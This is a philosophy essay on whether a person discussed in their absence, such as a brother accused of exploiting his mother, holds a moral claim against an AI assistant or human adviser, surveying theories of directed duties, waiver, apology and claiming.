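# Claims of absent people against an AI assistant that is asked about them

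## What would it mean for an absent person to have a claim against an AI assistant?

People ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude whether a partner's behaviour is normal, how to answer a colleague's email, or what to say to a neighbour or a sister. The person being discussed, here called the absent party, takes no part in the conversation and usually never learns that it happened. The person typing, whom the assistant is there to help, is called the user. Most people would agree that an assistant ought to be fair to the absent party, but it is much less clear what kind of failure unfairness would be. It might only be a flaw in the assistant's work, like a wrong date, or it might be something done to the absent party, who then has a complaint of their own. Moral philosophers have a vocabulary for this difference, though they developed it with human beings in mind.

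Suppose Dana tells an assistant that her brother Tom borrowed £4,000 from their mother and will not repay it. She asks for a message telling the rest of the family that Tom exploits their mother. The money was in fact a gift, but Dana does not know this and believes everything she types. The assistant does not know it either, because all its information about Tom comes from Dana. Tom could correct the mistake in a sentence, but he is not there, and nobody has told him about the conversation.

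Suppose the assistant writes the message as Dana wants it, in strong terms. Something has gone wrong. Has anyone wronged Tom?

### Doing wrong and wronging someone

In *What is it to Wrong Someone?*, the philosopher Thompson distinguishes doing wrong from wronging someone. On the common-sense view, you would wrong Sylvia if you killed her because she was one place ahead of you on the waiting list for law school, and also if you killed her because her organs could save five patients. In both cases, you owe it to her not to kill her. Thompson suggests that if you lie to someone who is prying unjustly into your affairs, you may have good reason to be ashamed of the lie, but the snooper is "the occasion, not the victim" of your lapse and has no grievance.

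Your duty not to kill Sylvia is a directed duty, which means that you owe it to her and would wrong her by breaking it. A duty owed to nobody in particular is undirected. Jonker (2017), in *In Defense of Directed Duties*, gives the example of cutting down a redwood for fun, which many people would call wrong without being able to name anyone it wrongs. A person can be wronged in this sense without being harmed or finding out.

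Sylvia has a claim against you. The American jurist Wesley Hohfeld, writing about law in the early twentieth century, treated a claim and its matching duty as a single relation described from either side. Thompson compares them to "less than" and "greater than". If three is less than five, then five is greater than three, and no extra fact is needed. Likewise, if the assistant has a duty to Tom to describe him fairly, then Tom has a claim against the assistant that it describe him fairly. The relation therefore requires both someone who can hold a claim and someone who can owe a duty. If an AI system cannot owe anybody anything, then Tom has no claim against it, however innocent he is and however nasty the message.

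A claim is also different from a liberty, though people call both "rights." Dana may well have a right to grumble about her brother, in the sense that she has no duty to keep quiet. That liberty doesn't give her a claim to anyone's help in grumbling. It also doesn't determine what a helper owes Tom, because directed duties hold between pairs, and the assistant's duties to Tom are separate from Dana's.

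A duty can be about Tom but owed to someone else. Jonker considers a promise that Jane makes to Diana and that would benefit a third person, Timmy. Jane owes it to Diana to keep the promise. Timmy may lose a good deal if she breaks it, but the promise alone does not give her a duty to him. An assistant's duty in Dana's case could have the same structure. An assistant that advises her well would tell her to check whether the money was a loan before she accuses anyone, because otherwise she will look foolish, or worse, when their mother explains. The content of that duty is entirely about Tom, but the assistant owes it to Dana.

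A rule that protects Tom doesn't automatically give him a claim either. Thompson imagines a divine law, given to one people alone, that forbids them to kill any rational creature. The law would make outsiders safer, but nothing in it, as Thompson describes it, puts them in a position to hold that people to it. He compares them to rare birds protected by environmental legislation. An AI company could write a rule that its assistant must never insult people outside the conversation. Tom would benefit from that rule, perhaps a lot, but so far he would be like the birds, protected without having a claim.

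So "do not call Tom an exploiter on this evidence" could state a duty to Tom, to Dana or to nobody. An onlooker could not tell which as long as the assistant follows the rule. The difference shows when somebody wants to release the assistant from the duty, or when the assistant has already broken it.

### Who may waive, complain and forgive

Darwall's *Bipolar Obligation* (2013) describes what the holder of a claim can do that other people cannot. Someone who has received a promise can release the promiser or insist that the promise be kept. If the promiser fails, the same person can complain, seek an apology or compensation, and forgive. Philosophers call this kind of authority standing. Darwall compares it with private law, where the injured party decides whether to sue, and contrasts it with criminal law, where the public and its representatives decide whether to prosecute. Anyone may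 blame a promise-breaker, as a member of the moral community, but only the person who received the promise has the discretion to hold the promise-breaker personally to account or let the matter go.

Apology has the same structure. Darwall says that a victim who finds an expression of remorse in the wrongdoer's diary has not found an apology, because the wrongdoer did not address it to her.

Jonker thinks parts of this list are less reliable than they look. Anyone can demand that a promise be kept, or blame the person who breaks it. If someone promised to help Stephanie move house and is lingering over coffee with you, you can tell him to get going, and think less of him if he stays. Waiver is also an imperfect guide. Nobody can validly consent to their own enslavement, yet enslaving a person surely wrongs that person. And a legal rule could make a search of someone's home depend on a judge's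 consent without the resident's protection being owed to the judge. Jonker relies instead on what happens after the wrong. The apology and redress should go to the person wronged, and only that person can forgive. This holds even when that person can no longer receive the apology, as when a killer would have had to apologise to the particular person he killed.

Jonker's objections seem right, but waiver is still useful in a case like Tom's. Being called an exploiter in front of one's family is very different from slavery. Tom could tell his sister to say whatever she likes about him, and if he did, he would have little to complain about. The power to waive a claim is therefore a good test here of whether someone has one, though it doesn't define what a claim is.

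Apply it to Dana. Suppose the assistant suggests a milder draft and she replies that she wants the harsh one and will take the consequences. If the assistant's only duty was to serve her interests, that reply goes a long way towards settling the matter, since she can accept a risk to herself. If the duty is to Tom, her reply releases the assistant from nothing. She can no more waive his claim than she can forgive a debt that someone owes to him. Any user can type "just write it", so the direction of the duty decides how much those words can do. (Whether Tom's claim would outweigh what the assistant owes Dana is another matter. A claim can be real and still lose.)

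Suppose Dana reads the harsh draft, thinks better of it and deletes it before anyone in the family sees it. If the assistant's duty was to keep Dana out of trouble, its lapse has done no harm. But Tom may still have a complaint if he had a claim to fair treatment in the reply itself, because the assistant broke that duty when it wrote the draft. An example from Jonker makes complaints without harm more plausible. Someone reads your diary and finds only remarks about the weather, which he could have got from public sources. You have lost nothing you can point to, but he has still intruded on you. The parallel is imperfect because a diary is part of your private life, whereas a draft on Dana's screen doesn't obviously intrude on anything of Tom's. The diary example shows that someone can wrong you without harming you, but it takes further argument to show that an unsent draft wrongs Tom.

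Direction also determines who should receive an apology. When Dana finds out about the gift, she may send the assistant an angry message, and it may apologise for having encouraged her. That could be proper, since one act can wrong two people. Jonker's example is a boy caught stealing, who apologises to the shopkeeper for the theft and to his mother for the disappointment. But Tom would still be owed his own apology, and Dana cannot accept one on his behalf.

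A sceptic could accept all of this as a description of how people talk but deny that it describes anything fundamental. Darwall points to rule consequentialists, who judge acts by the rules that would do most good if people followed them. They can endorse a practice in which promisers answer to promisees because the practice is useful, but on their view the underlying duty is to follow useful rules, and that duty is not owed to anyone. One of Jonker's main questions is what a community would lose if it stopped thinking in terms of directed duties. He told Knowledge at Wharton, a business-school publication, that the Confucians of ancient China never spoke of duties at all, directed or otherwise, and that he does not regard directed duties as the only possible basis for a moral culture. His answer is that people care whether others take account of their interests, as well as how those interests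 fare. Tom, for example, might mind if he ever saw the draft and found that his side of the story had counted for nothing, even if no relative had read it.

### What could make it true that someone wronged Tom?

Thompson has a more radical worry. Say that the message wrongs Tom. What in the world makes that statement true?

Thompson starts outside morality, where the answer is easier. One chess player can wrong another by cheating because both are playing chess, and one party to a contract can wrong the other because both come under the same law. Thompson argues that such relations always need a common order, and that people on both sides must typically be able to grasp it, in a way that is no accident. He imagines two peoples, the Lombards and the Schlombards, who have never had any contact but whose legal systems happen to match in every detail. A Lombard and a Schlombard meet in the Alps,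 go through the ceremony that makes a contract, and leave convinced that they have one. Thompson thinks both are mistaken, because one has in mind a claim under Lombard law, the other has in mind a duty under Schlombard law, and no single law covers them both.

Thompson finds three answers in the tradition to the question of what the common order is when the wrong is moral, and a serious objection to each.

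- **A shared social practice**, which is David Hume's answer. People who grew up outside our practice could then expect kindness from us but could not hold claims against us. Thompson finds this morally intolerable, because kindness might recommend killing a few outsiders to bring a better way of life to the rest.
- **A shared human nature**, which is Aristotle's. This covers every human being. But it turns our knowledge of injustice into knowledge about our own species, and nobody acquires that knowledge by fieldwork, as we learned about the liver. Its defenders owe an account of how else we get it. They must also say something about intelligent Martians, whom it leaves out.
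- **Shared rational agency**, which is Kant's. This takes in the Martians. It also requires that reasoners with wholly separate origins live under one and the same moral law, when they might merely have two laws with the same content, as the Lombards and Schlombards do. Thompson thinks that anyone with even a mildly naturalistic view of the world will struggle to accept this.

He leaves the puzzle open. Jonker doubts that there is a special puzzle. He says that once we have explained who counts as a judge, what judges may do and why a legal system has them, no deep question about the nature of judges remains. He expects the same to be true of directed duties, though he allows that he could be wrong. We would still have to explain where moral norms get their force, but that question arises for the redwood as much as for Sylvia.

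The disagreement probably doesn't need to be resolved for Tom and a human adviser. They belong to the same species, both can reason, and they very likely share many customs, so each of the three answers places them in a common order. Tom's ignorance of the conversation is not an obstacle on Thompson's account. Thompson requires only that people of the relevant kind typically come to understand such relations, and he counts even infants among those we can wrong. Tom would understand the complaint as soon as somebody showed him the message. The three answers may disagree when one party is a machine, which is one source of doubt about whether an AI can owe anything.

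### Three conditions

For Tom to have a claim against the assistant, three things have to be true.

1. His absence must be no bar. Demanding, complaining and forgiving are things that people do to one another, and Tom will do none of them, because he will never hear of the conversation. One might conclude that he has no claim, or only that he has a claim he will never use.
2. Hearsay must be no bar. Hearsay here has its everyday sense of information about a person that comes only from someone else's report. The assistant has never dealt with Tom. It has Dana's description of him, which is wrong on the point that matters most. Even if it can owe something to a man it knows only in this way, it can hardly owe him a reply that reflects the gift, since nobody in the conversation knows about the gift. His claim would have to be to something that the assistant could provide while as much in the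 dark as Dana.
3. The assistant must be capable of being the duty-bearer, the one who owes the duty and against whom Tom holds the claim.

Neither absence nor hearsay is specific to computers, so a human adviser can serve as a test case for both. Suppose Dana rings an advice line and tells the same story to a volunteer who has never met her or her brother, and the volunteer writes the message for her. The volunteer has to be a stranger, because an old friend might remember that Dana exaggerates, or might ring her mother, and so have better evidence than the assistant has. Nobody doubts that the volunteer can owe things to people. If the volunteer does Tom no wrong, because he is absent or because all the information is second-hand, then the assistant does him none either, whatever kind of thing an AI is. If the volunteer does wrong him, then neither his absence nor the hearsay rules out his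 claim, and any remaining doubt has to be about the assistant.

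## What makes a duty owed to a particular person?

An adviser who has heard only Dana's side ought not to call Tom an exploiter. Most people would accept that the volunteer has this duty, and that the assistant has it too if it can owe duties at all. We will assume for now that it can. Philosophers disagree about what would make this a duty to Tom in particular. Those in one tradition base it on what Tom stands to lose, and those in another on what he has the power to decide.

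### Interests and powers

On the interest theory, an adviser owes a duty to Tom when Tom's interests are the reason for the duty. Raz (1988), in *The Nature of Rights*, gave the theory its best-known form. On his definition, a being has a right if and only if it can have rights and, other things being equal, some aspect of its well-being is a sufficient reason for holding somebody else to be under a duty. McBride (2018), in *Raz's Definition of a Right*, calls this definition enormously influential but hard to parse. Kharagpur College (2020) points out in lecture notes that the definition leaves open what makes a reason sufficient.

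The best argument for the theory is that it accounts for our duties to people who cannot speak up for themselves. A baby cannot demand anything or release anyone from a duty, yet we plainly owe babies a great deal, and their interests explain why.

On this account, Tom's interest in his family not believing that he fleeces his mother looks like reason enough for a duty. That interest doesn't depend on his being in the conversation. If anything, his absence makes it more pressing, since he cannot correct the story. Protecting it requires very little of the adviser, perhaps just asking whether the money was a loan.

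But Tom is not the only person with something at stake. His mother would hate the message too. If a broken promise upsets the person it was made to so badly that her work suffers, her employer had an interest in the promise being kept, but nobody thinks the promiser owed it to the employer. An interest theorist can reply that having an interest is necessary but not sufficient for holding a claim. That is fair, but the theory still needs a way to pick out the right person.

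According to course notes from Pomona College, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart held that the right-holder is the person who controls the duty. His view, called the will theory, rejects the idea that the right-holder is simply whoever benefits from the duty. Sreenivasan (2005), in *A Hybrid Theory of Claim-Rights*, lists the three powers that make up full control for Hart: to waive the duty or leave it in force, to enforce it or not after a breach, and to waive the compensation that a breach makes due. Jonker, in *Contractualist Justification and the Direction of a Duty*, writes that on the will theory someone owes you a duty if and only if you have the power to demand that they perform it or to release them from it.

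The will theory handles promises well. Diana, but not Timmy, can release Jane from her promise to look after him. The theory also handles the case where Jane promises to come unless Timmy says she needn't. Timmy can then release her from coming, but only Diana can cancel the whole arrangement or give someone else her power to do so. Similarly, a company could build an assistant that softens accusations unless the user insists on the harsh version. Dana, as the user, could switch the softening off, but that would not show that the assistant had owed it to her.

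Tom doesn't release the adviser, because he doesn't know that the question has come up. But he can still have the power to do so, just as a sleeping creditor keeps the power to forgive a debt even though she can't use it until she wakes. Tom is a competent adult who lacks only one piece of information, so on the will theory he keeps his power but can't use it while he is absent. The adviser therefore has nobody to ask for a release, and the duty stands.

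This assumes that Tom has the power to release the adviser. Jonker, drawing on Simon Căbulea May, objects that we apparently have to settle whether the adviser owes Tom the duty before we can find out whether Tom has that power. Someone who demands what they are owed differs from a tyrant issuing orders because the duty existed before the demand. So under the will theory, Tom's claim survives his absence if he has one, but we can't use the theory to determine whether he does.

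Sreenivasan's hybrid theory tries to combine the two approaches. Roughly, you hold the claim if the amount of control you have over the duty is, by design, the amount that serves your interests best. Jonker replies with the example of Thandi, a stranger to a promise between other people. She has no control over the promise, and this serves her interests best because control would only burden her with responsibility. On a strict reading, the theory then implies that the promiser owes performance to her. Many people in Dana's story are in Thandi's position, such as a neighbour three streets away who has never heard of the family.

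Jonker thinks the interest and will theories answer different questions. One is why the adviser owes the duty to Tom and not to somebody else, and interests are the natural place to look for an answer. The other is what difference that makes to what people may do, which is more naturally answered by looking at powers. De Kenessey, in *Distinguishing Directed Obligation*, points out that looking for smoke is a good way to find fires, though "that which causes smoke" is a terrible account of what fire is. Similarly, being able to demand, resent and forgive is a good sign that a duty is owed to someone, but it doesn't explain what owing it to them is.

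### What an adviser could justify to Tom

If interests explain why the adviser owes the duty to Tom, we still need a way to tell which interests count. T. M. Scanlon's contractualism offers a procedure. In this theory, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject, given that everyone is looking for principles they can share. To test a principle, you compare the most serious objection anyone has to permitting the conduct with the most serious objection anyone has to forbidding it, and see which is weightier. You never add different people's objections together.

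Take a principle that lets advisers endorse damaging accusations on one person's word whenever the person asking would like that. Someone in Tom's position can object that it exposes his good name to any relative with a grievance and a keyboard. Someone in Dana's position can object to the opposite principle that it gets her a more careful message than she wanted. Tom's objection looks much the stronger. And since nobody adds the objections up, it would make no difference if a million users each slightly preferred an assistant that agreed with them. (A principle that forbade advisers to discuss absent people at all would fare badly, because people in Dana's position often need help with a relative who really is behaving terribly.)

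Nobody has to consult Tom to run this test, because it concerns the position he occupies. Jonker makes this explicit with the idea of a generic interest. You have a generic interest in something if it is reasonable, and reasonably foreseeable, that a representative person in your position would care about it. In Scanlon's example, a mother promises her daughter an heirloom sewing machine that the daughter secretly doesn't want. On Jonker's reading, the mother still owes the machine to her daughter, because being able to count on a promise matters to people who receive promises. Even if Tom didn't care what his cousins think, the adviser would still owe the duty to him, and could know this without knowing anything about his temperament.

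Does this give Tom a claim, or only show that the message is wrong? In an objection that Jonker discusses, Margaret Gilbert asks why breaking a principle should give one person a special complaint. If Amina promises to ring Barry on Monday and doesn't, anybody can see as well as Barry can that she has broken the principle about promises. Jonker answers that the duty is owed to the person whose generic interest wins the comparison. Amina's duty exists because of what people in Barry's position have at stake, so she owes it to Barry.

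R. Jay Wallace goes further in *The Moral Nexus*, where he holds that claims of this kind make up the whole of right and wrong between persons. In an interview for the APA Blog's *Recently Published Book Spotlight* (2019), he starts from the assumption that nobody matters more than anybody else, and argues that a moral theory has to explain two further things. First, moral requirements rule options out, whereas ordinary reasons only count against them. Second, breaking a moral requirement is never just a private failing, because it gives other people grounds for blame. He thinks both facts make sense if morality consists of claims that particular people hold against us, and that neither does if it consists of instructions to produce good outcomes.

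Wallace thinks you can owe a duty to someone with whom you have no existing relationship, though some philosophers disagree. You owe it to strangers on the pavement not to block their way, and he thinks we owe it to future people not to leave them a planet hostile to human life. If duties can be owed to people who don't exist yet, then on his view Tom's absence doesn't rule out a duty owed to him.

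Kumar (2020), in *The Moral Nexus*, a review with the same title as Wallace's book, is sympathetic but unconvinced that every such wrong wrongs somebody. Rich people who never give anything to relieve poverty act wrongly, and those in need have good reason to hold them to account. But donors have wide discretion about whom to help and how, and Kumar finds it implausible that a rich person who gives nothing wrongs each person who might have received something. By the same reasoning, Tom could reasonably object to the message and even blame the adviser, even if the adviser had not wronged him.

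Kumar's doubt is reasonable in the case of poverty. It seems weaker here, because much of its force comes from the donor's freedom to choose whom to help. The adviser has no such freedom, since the accusation in the message is against one named man.

### The person who should get the apology

Jonker (2020) proposes a repair theory in *Directed Duties and Moral Repair*. On this theory, someone owes you a duty if, when they break it, you are the proper recipient of apology and redress and have the power to forgive them independently.

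The word "independently" matters because outsiders can forgive too. Jonker discusses a scene from the film *Amazing Grace* in which the Duke of Clarence runs out of money at cards and offers to bet his slave, and the anti-slavery politician William Wilberforce walks out. Wilberforce might one day forgive the Duke, but it would be improper for him to do so without considering whether the slave had. The slave need not consider Wilberforce at all when deciding whether to forgive.

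Tom loses more by being absent on this account than on the other three. While he knows nothing, nobody can apologise to him, and he can't forgive. But a murderer is still answerable to his victim, who can no longer hear an apology. And if you wrong a small child and apologise to his mother, you can't tell him twenty years later that the matter is closed. So a claim can survive even when repair is impossible. Tom is better placed than the murder victim, since a phone call from his sister would make an apology possible.

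| Account | Does the adviser owe the duty to Tom? | What does his absence take away? |
|---|---|---|
| Interest theory | Yes, if his interest in his good name is reason enough for the duty | Nothing |
| Will theory | Yes, if he has the power to release the adviser, which the theory cannot establish by itself | The use of the power, but not the power |
| Justifiability | Yes for Wallace; for Scanlon he has a good objection, which may fall short of a claim | Nothing, since the test concerns anyone in his position |
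| Repair theory | Yes, if an apology for the message should go to him | Apology and forgiveness, until he learns of the message |

### Unfairness that does no harm

So far the message has been on its way to the family. In a second version of the story, Dana asks whether Tom is exploiting their mother, the assistant agrees that he is, and she never acts on the answer. She already thought so, she is no colder to him afterwards, and nobody else hears about it. Has the assistant wronged Tom, or has it merely said something unfair?

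Whether the interest theory supports a duty to the absent person depends on how the theory is worded. On Jonker's version, someone owes you a duty only if breaking it would set back one of your interests, and here it is hard to name an interest that suffers. Raz's definition requires only an interest that is reason enough for the duty, and such a duty can exist even if some breaches turn out to be harmless. For example, we owe it to pedestrians to drive carefully, and a driver who speeds past one without hitting them has still broken that duty. Applying Raz's version here requires the further premise that agreeing with one-sided accusations is risky in the way that fast driving is. That premise seems reasonable, since the assistant can't tell which users will drop the matter and which will call their relatives about it.

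Another way to rescue the interest theory is to find an interest that the conversation did set back. One candidate is our interest in having others take account of our interests, which Jonker calls a second-order interest. His example is falling ill on the day you promised to help a friend move house. You have a good excuse, but you still ought to tell her, because she has reason to want to know whether you cared. If Tom has this interest against the assistant, the conversation set it back at once, whatever Dana did next. But the example involves two friends. It is less clear that people have the same interest in the attitude of a stranger on an advice line, and with a machine it depends on whether the machine has any attitude at all.

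The will theory can accommodate harmless wrongs in general, because it doesn't depend on harm. But here it needs the premise that Tom has authority over what an adviser says about him in private. Many people would doubt that premise, and the theory, as before, cannot establish it.

A verdict follows most directly from Wallace's account. As Kumar explains it, an agent wrongs the holder of a claim by leaving that claim out of account in deciding what to do, whatever happens as a result. A volunteer who tells Dana what she wants to hear, without considering whether it is true of Tom, has done this. Interests still help determine whether Tom has a claim, because he has one only if conduct of this type stands to affect people in his position. The account therefore needs much the same premise as Raz's version, that casual agreement tends to be repeated to others.

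On the repair theory, the test is whether the volunteer would owe Tom an apology. If they met by chance a year later and the volunteer learned about the gift, it wouldn't sound absurd to say "I once told your sister you were exploiting your mother, and I'm sorry", though it would sound rather scrupulous. Jonker allows that some harms are too slight to call for an apology, such as a friend missing her favourite programme because she had to stand in for you on moving day. A single sentence of agreement, forgotten overnight, may be just as slight. The repair theory can show that the volunteer owed Tom a duty only if that sentence was serious enough to call for an apology.

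A wrong with no consequences is small on any of these views, but it is probably still a real wrong on most of them. The main reason to think so is that the adviser risked harming Tom's reputation, and that reason holds without settling what Tom is entitled to in other people's private conversations.

### The utilitarian alternative

Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall. Mark Nelson has argued that they therefore can't make sense of wronging a person, since every offence would be against the total and never against the victim. The blog post *Wronging for Utilitarians* (2015) replies that his argument doesn't apply to utilitarians who value each person's welfare as a separate good in its own right, and not just as a contribution to a sum. On this view, an agent wrongs a person by giving too little weight to that person's interests in particular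 and so harming them without justification.

The post supports this with an argument that starts from W. D. Ross's view that we have several basic duties, including duties to keep promises, to show gratitude, to do good and not to harm. Everyone agrees that Ross can explain how one person wrongs another. If we keep only the duties to do good and not to harm, and give them equal weight, we get more or less utilitarianism, which can explain how one person wrongs another in the same way Ross did.

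Nelson also complains that the view spreads wronging too widely, to everyone whom an act indirectly leaves worse off. The post accepts part of this. An agent who knows that hurting Bob will also seriously hurt Claire wrongs them both, and when we hesitate to say so in other cases, it is usually because the agent had the indirect victim less clearly in mind. Jonker similarly thinks that a harm foreseeable and serious enough to guide what you do is grounds for a separate duty to the person who would suffer it. So if the adviser can see that the message will also distress Tom's mother, the adviser may owe something to her as well, which is not a problem for the utilitarian.

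Waiver is harder to account for. Suppose Tom does hear about the draft and tells his sister to send it. The adviser can see that he is hiding his feelings and that the message will hurt him badly. Helping Dana might then be unkind, but Tom has given up much of his complaint. If wronging someone means harming them unduly, this is hard to explain, because the harm is as large as before. The utilitarian can say that people usually know their own interests, so Tom's consent is evidence that the harm is small. But a release works even when the person giving it is mistaken about himself. The utilitarian has similar trouble explaining why a debt remains when failing to repay it would do almost no harm, as when a rich lender would never miss the ten pounds he is owed.

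Apology raises a similar problem. A utilitarian can recommend apologising to Tom because it would comfort him, or because people who have to apologise become more careful. Jonker answers that apologising to redwoods could well teach us to respect them, but we don't ordinarily think we owe redwoods an apology. If the benefits of apologising fully explained why we owe Tom an apology, he would differ from a redwood only in how much good the apology does.

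A utilitarian can still say that ordinary ideas about release and apology are useful habits with nothing deeper behind them. (*Does it matter whether we do wrong?* (Kadlac 2015) proposes the opposite simplification, giving up the bare notion of wrongness and keeping only the wronging of particular people.) This utilitarian can criticise the adviser for gambling with Tom's reputation, but must accept that Tom has nothing to forgive once Dana closes the laptop and the gamble has done no harm.

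## Must a person be able to make a claim in order to have it?

Tom demands nothing of the volunteer, because he has never heard of the conversation. His silence should matter most if we explain moral duties by the demands people can make of one another, as Darwall does. On a quick reading, Darwall's theory implies that Tom has no claim.

### Reasons that come from someone's authority

A man on a crowded train is standing on your foot. He has a reason to move because it hurts you, and that reason doesn't depend on anyone's authority. Darwall thinks the man also has a different kind of reason, because you are entitled to demand that he get off and he violates your right by staying. Darwall calls such a reason second-personal, meaning that it would not exist unless one person had the authority to address a demand to another. He gives a milder example in *From the Second Person*, an interview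 with 3:AM, where he says that being asked a question by the interviewer gives him some reason to answer.

Orders show how authority leads to accountability. *The Second Person Standpoint*, a review of the book in which Darwall set out the theory, discusses a sergeant who orders a private to do push-ups. The order gives the private a reason to do them even if they achieve nothing. If he refuses, he not only makes a mistake but is accountable to the sergeant, whom he has in some sense wronged. Without authority, a demand would only be pressure, and a person whose orders gave nobody a reason to comply would hardly have authority. Darwall holds that we cannot explain any one of demands, authority, second-personal reasons and accountability without the other three.

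Anyone who addresses a demand also makes assumptions about both sides. You assume that you have the authority to tell the man to move. You assume too that he can recognise this and move because of it. Darwall takes the point from P. F. Strawson's work on resentment and from Gary Watson, who calls it a constraint on moral address. It makes no sense to demand that a wasp leave you alone, however loudly you do it. The volunteer on the advice line can obviously understand a complaint and act on it, so this condition gives no trouble in the human case. (Whether an AI system could meet it is a separate question.)

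### Resentment and blame

If the volunteer wrongs Tom, Tom can resent it as something done to him. Anyone else who hears the story can blame the volunteer, and the volunteer can feel guilty, which Darwall treats as a way of blaming oneself. Darwall draws the same contrast for broken promises. He calls Tom's discretion to hold the volunteer personally to account "individual authority", and the standing that everyone shares, including Tom and the volunteer, "representative authority". A stranger who overlooks the message does not release the volunteer from accountability.

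Darwall argues that a victim's individual authority to complain cannot exist without everyone else's authority to blame the wrongdoer. His example comes from an exchange with Wallace about Robert Mugabe, who as ruler of Zimbabwe had his political opponents beaten. If they complained to him, he could hear them out politely, or put up with their anger as a consequence of what he did, without accepting the complaint. To accept it, he must think their resentment justified, and that means blaming himself. But anyone could blame him for the same thing, so he cannot admit that he wronged them without also admitting that he did wrong.

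One objection is that Darwall's theory is then less second-personal than it sounds. If Tom can demand fair treatment only because everyone can demand it for him, he seems merely to be joining in the community's demand. A volunteer who treated him fairly for the community's sake would do the right thing without regarding him as having a say. Darwall can answer that individual authority may depend on the community's authority and still be distinct from it, just as a cheque is worthless without a bank but only the account holder can sign it. The objector can reply that Tom's special powers, such as release and forgiveness, all concern a duty that already exists. A sincere apology to Tom would have to admit that the volunteer ignored a claim Tom held before the message was written, and on Darwall's view the community's demand was what made the duty binding at that point.

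The objection has some force as a point about the volunteer's motives. But one proposed remedy, basing each duty on reasons that only the two people share, suits friends much better than strangers. Tom and the volunteer have no history that could supply such reasons. Darwall's version at least allows claims between people who will never meet.

### What remains if Tom's claim fails

In *Why Obligations Can't Be Bipolar (Directed) All the Way Down*, Darwall grants for the sake of argument that every moral duty is what he calls "bipolar", meaning owed to someone. He argues that we would still need the idea of an act being wrong, as well as the idea of it wronging someone.

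If you have promised things to two people and can keep only one promise, you owe each of them what you promised. To decide what to do, you have to ask which promise matters more, and the fact that it matters more is not something you owe to either person.

Darwall argues that comparing moral reasons, without using the idea of wrongness, doesn't tell you what you are obliged to do. He adapts a case from Frances Kamm. On your way to keep the more important promise, you meet an accident victim who will die without one of your kidneys. You have more moral reason to give up the kidney than to keep the promise, but nobody can reasonably demand a kidney from you. You would do no wrong either way. To know what you are obliged to do, you have to know what people could blame you for if you had no excuse, and blame is open to everyone.

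Darwall then compares the accident victim with a child drowning in a shallow pool, whom you could save by sacrificing your shoes. You would wrong the child by walking on, but you wouldn't wrong the accident victim by keeping your kidney. He sees no way to explain the difference without already assuming that walking on is wrong and keeping the kidney isn't. A defender of directed duties could answer that the child has a claim because rescue requires so little of you, whereas nobody has a claim to part of your body. That answer seems fair, but the two promises are harder to deal with, because somebody has to rank the claims and doesn't owe that ranking to anyone.

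If Tom has no claim, this argument helps him less than one might hope. Darwall shows that we need the idea of plain wrongness, but he stays neutral on whether any act is wrong without wronging someone. If the message was wrong only because it violated Tom's claim, then without the claim nothing is wrong with it. But perhaps the moral community could reasonably demand that advisers not back serious accusations on one person's word, just as it might demand that nobody wantonly destroy something beautiful. The volunteer would then still deserve blame for the message. Tom could blame the volunteer too, but he would have no more say than a stranger. He couldn't release the volunteer, and nobody would owe him an apology. On Jonker's repair theory, that is much the same as having no claim.

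### A claimant who never finds out

The most serious objection to Tom's claim starts from the definition of a second-personal reason. As *Theoretical Anarchism* quotes it, the validity of such a reason depends on relations of authority and accountability between people, and therefore on one person being able to address it to another. Tom cannot address anything to the volunteer. The private has no reason to do push-ups until he is ordered to, and if moral demands work like orders, the volunteer has no second-personal reason to be fair to Tom until Tom objects, by which time the family has read the message.

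*Rights and the second-person standpoint*, a critique of Darwall, finds a kind of paradox in two of his central claims: that addressing people gives them reasons they would not otherwise have had, and that all moral obligation works this way. If both are true, it is hard to see how anyone could owe anything to a person who has not spoken.

Darwall denies that moral demands begin when someone voices them. If they did, he points out, you would have no right to have people keep off your feet until you told them to. Someone who blames the man on the train is seconding a demand that already applied to him. So a person can hold a claim without ever asserting it, although a connection with the authority to assert it is still part of what a claim is.

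Feinberg (1970), in *The Nature and Value of Rights*, attaches even more importance to claiming. He imagines a world called Nowheresville, where people are kind, charitable and law-abiding but have no idea that others owe them anything. Drivers stop at red lights because they owe obedience to the law. When two cars collide, neither driver has a complaint against the other. A servant who gets no reward for excellent work does not feel wronged, because rewards are only favours.

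Feinberg even allows promises and contracts in Nowheresville, as long as people's duty to keep them is to God or a sovereign and never to each other. He compares this to a small boy who kicks his brother and will gladly apologise to his father, but bitterly resents having to apologise to his brother, because that would mean treating his brother as somebody he can wrong. An adviser would be in the boy's position if their duty to be fair about Tom were only to the managers of the advice line. Feinberg thinks that people in such a world lack a basic form of self-respect, since respecting a person may be thinking of them as a potential maker of claims.

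Feinberg separates making a claim from having one, so Tom may have a claim even though he makes none. You make claim to something when you demand it as yours, for instance by handing in the receipt for it. You claim that something is so when you assert it and insist that people take notice. Having a claim means being in a position to do these things, and Feinberg says explicitly that a person can be in that position without knowing it. An heir has a claim to the house even if nobody has told her about the will, and Tom could likewise have a claim he doesn't know about.

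Slander behind someone's back is a useful test because most people have firm views about it. Feinberg (1974), in *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations*, imagines that someone libels him among hundreds of people in a remote part of the country, who all come to despise him without his ever learning of it. He argues that the libel has injured him anyway. He would be enormously distressed if he found out, and that distress can't be explained by his wish to avoid distress alone. He must care about his good name for its own sake, and the libel damaged it whether or not he knew.

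That argument shows that the victim has lost something, but not that he has standing to complain while he knows nothing about it. The best reason to think he does is that the alternative is odd. If his standing began only when he found out, a slanderer could avoid wronging anyone by hiding the evidence well enough. Besides, victims who discover a slander complain about what the slanderer did at the time, perhaps years before they found out.

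Unlike this libel, which reaches hundreds of people, the volunteer's draft message goes first to Dana, who already believes it. The volunteer is also not knowingly spreading a lie. These differences affect how serious the wrong is, and perhaps whether the volunteer wrongs Tom at all. But they have nothing to do with Tom's ignorance, and if ignorance does not defeat the libel victim's claim, it does not defeat Tom's.

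### How possible must a complaint be?

If possible address is enough for a claim, whether someone has one depends on what "possible" means. On a very weak reading, a redwood could complain if it could talk, but that doesn't give redwoods claims. A very strong reading requires people to be able to complain here and now, so the sleeping creditor would have no claim until she woke. On a more sensible reading, address is possible in Tom's case because he is able to complain, the volunteer is able to respond, and only a missing piece of information prevents the complaint. Dana could supply that information in a minute, or a cousin could forward the message to him.

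If Dana tells no one and deletes the draft, Tom will almost certainly never find out, so he is very unlikely to complain. But a complaint is still possible in the sense that matters for having a claim, as it is for the victim of a well-hidden slander. Otherwise, Tom's claim would depend on how discreet his sister is.

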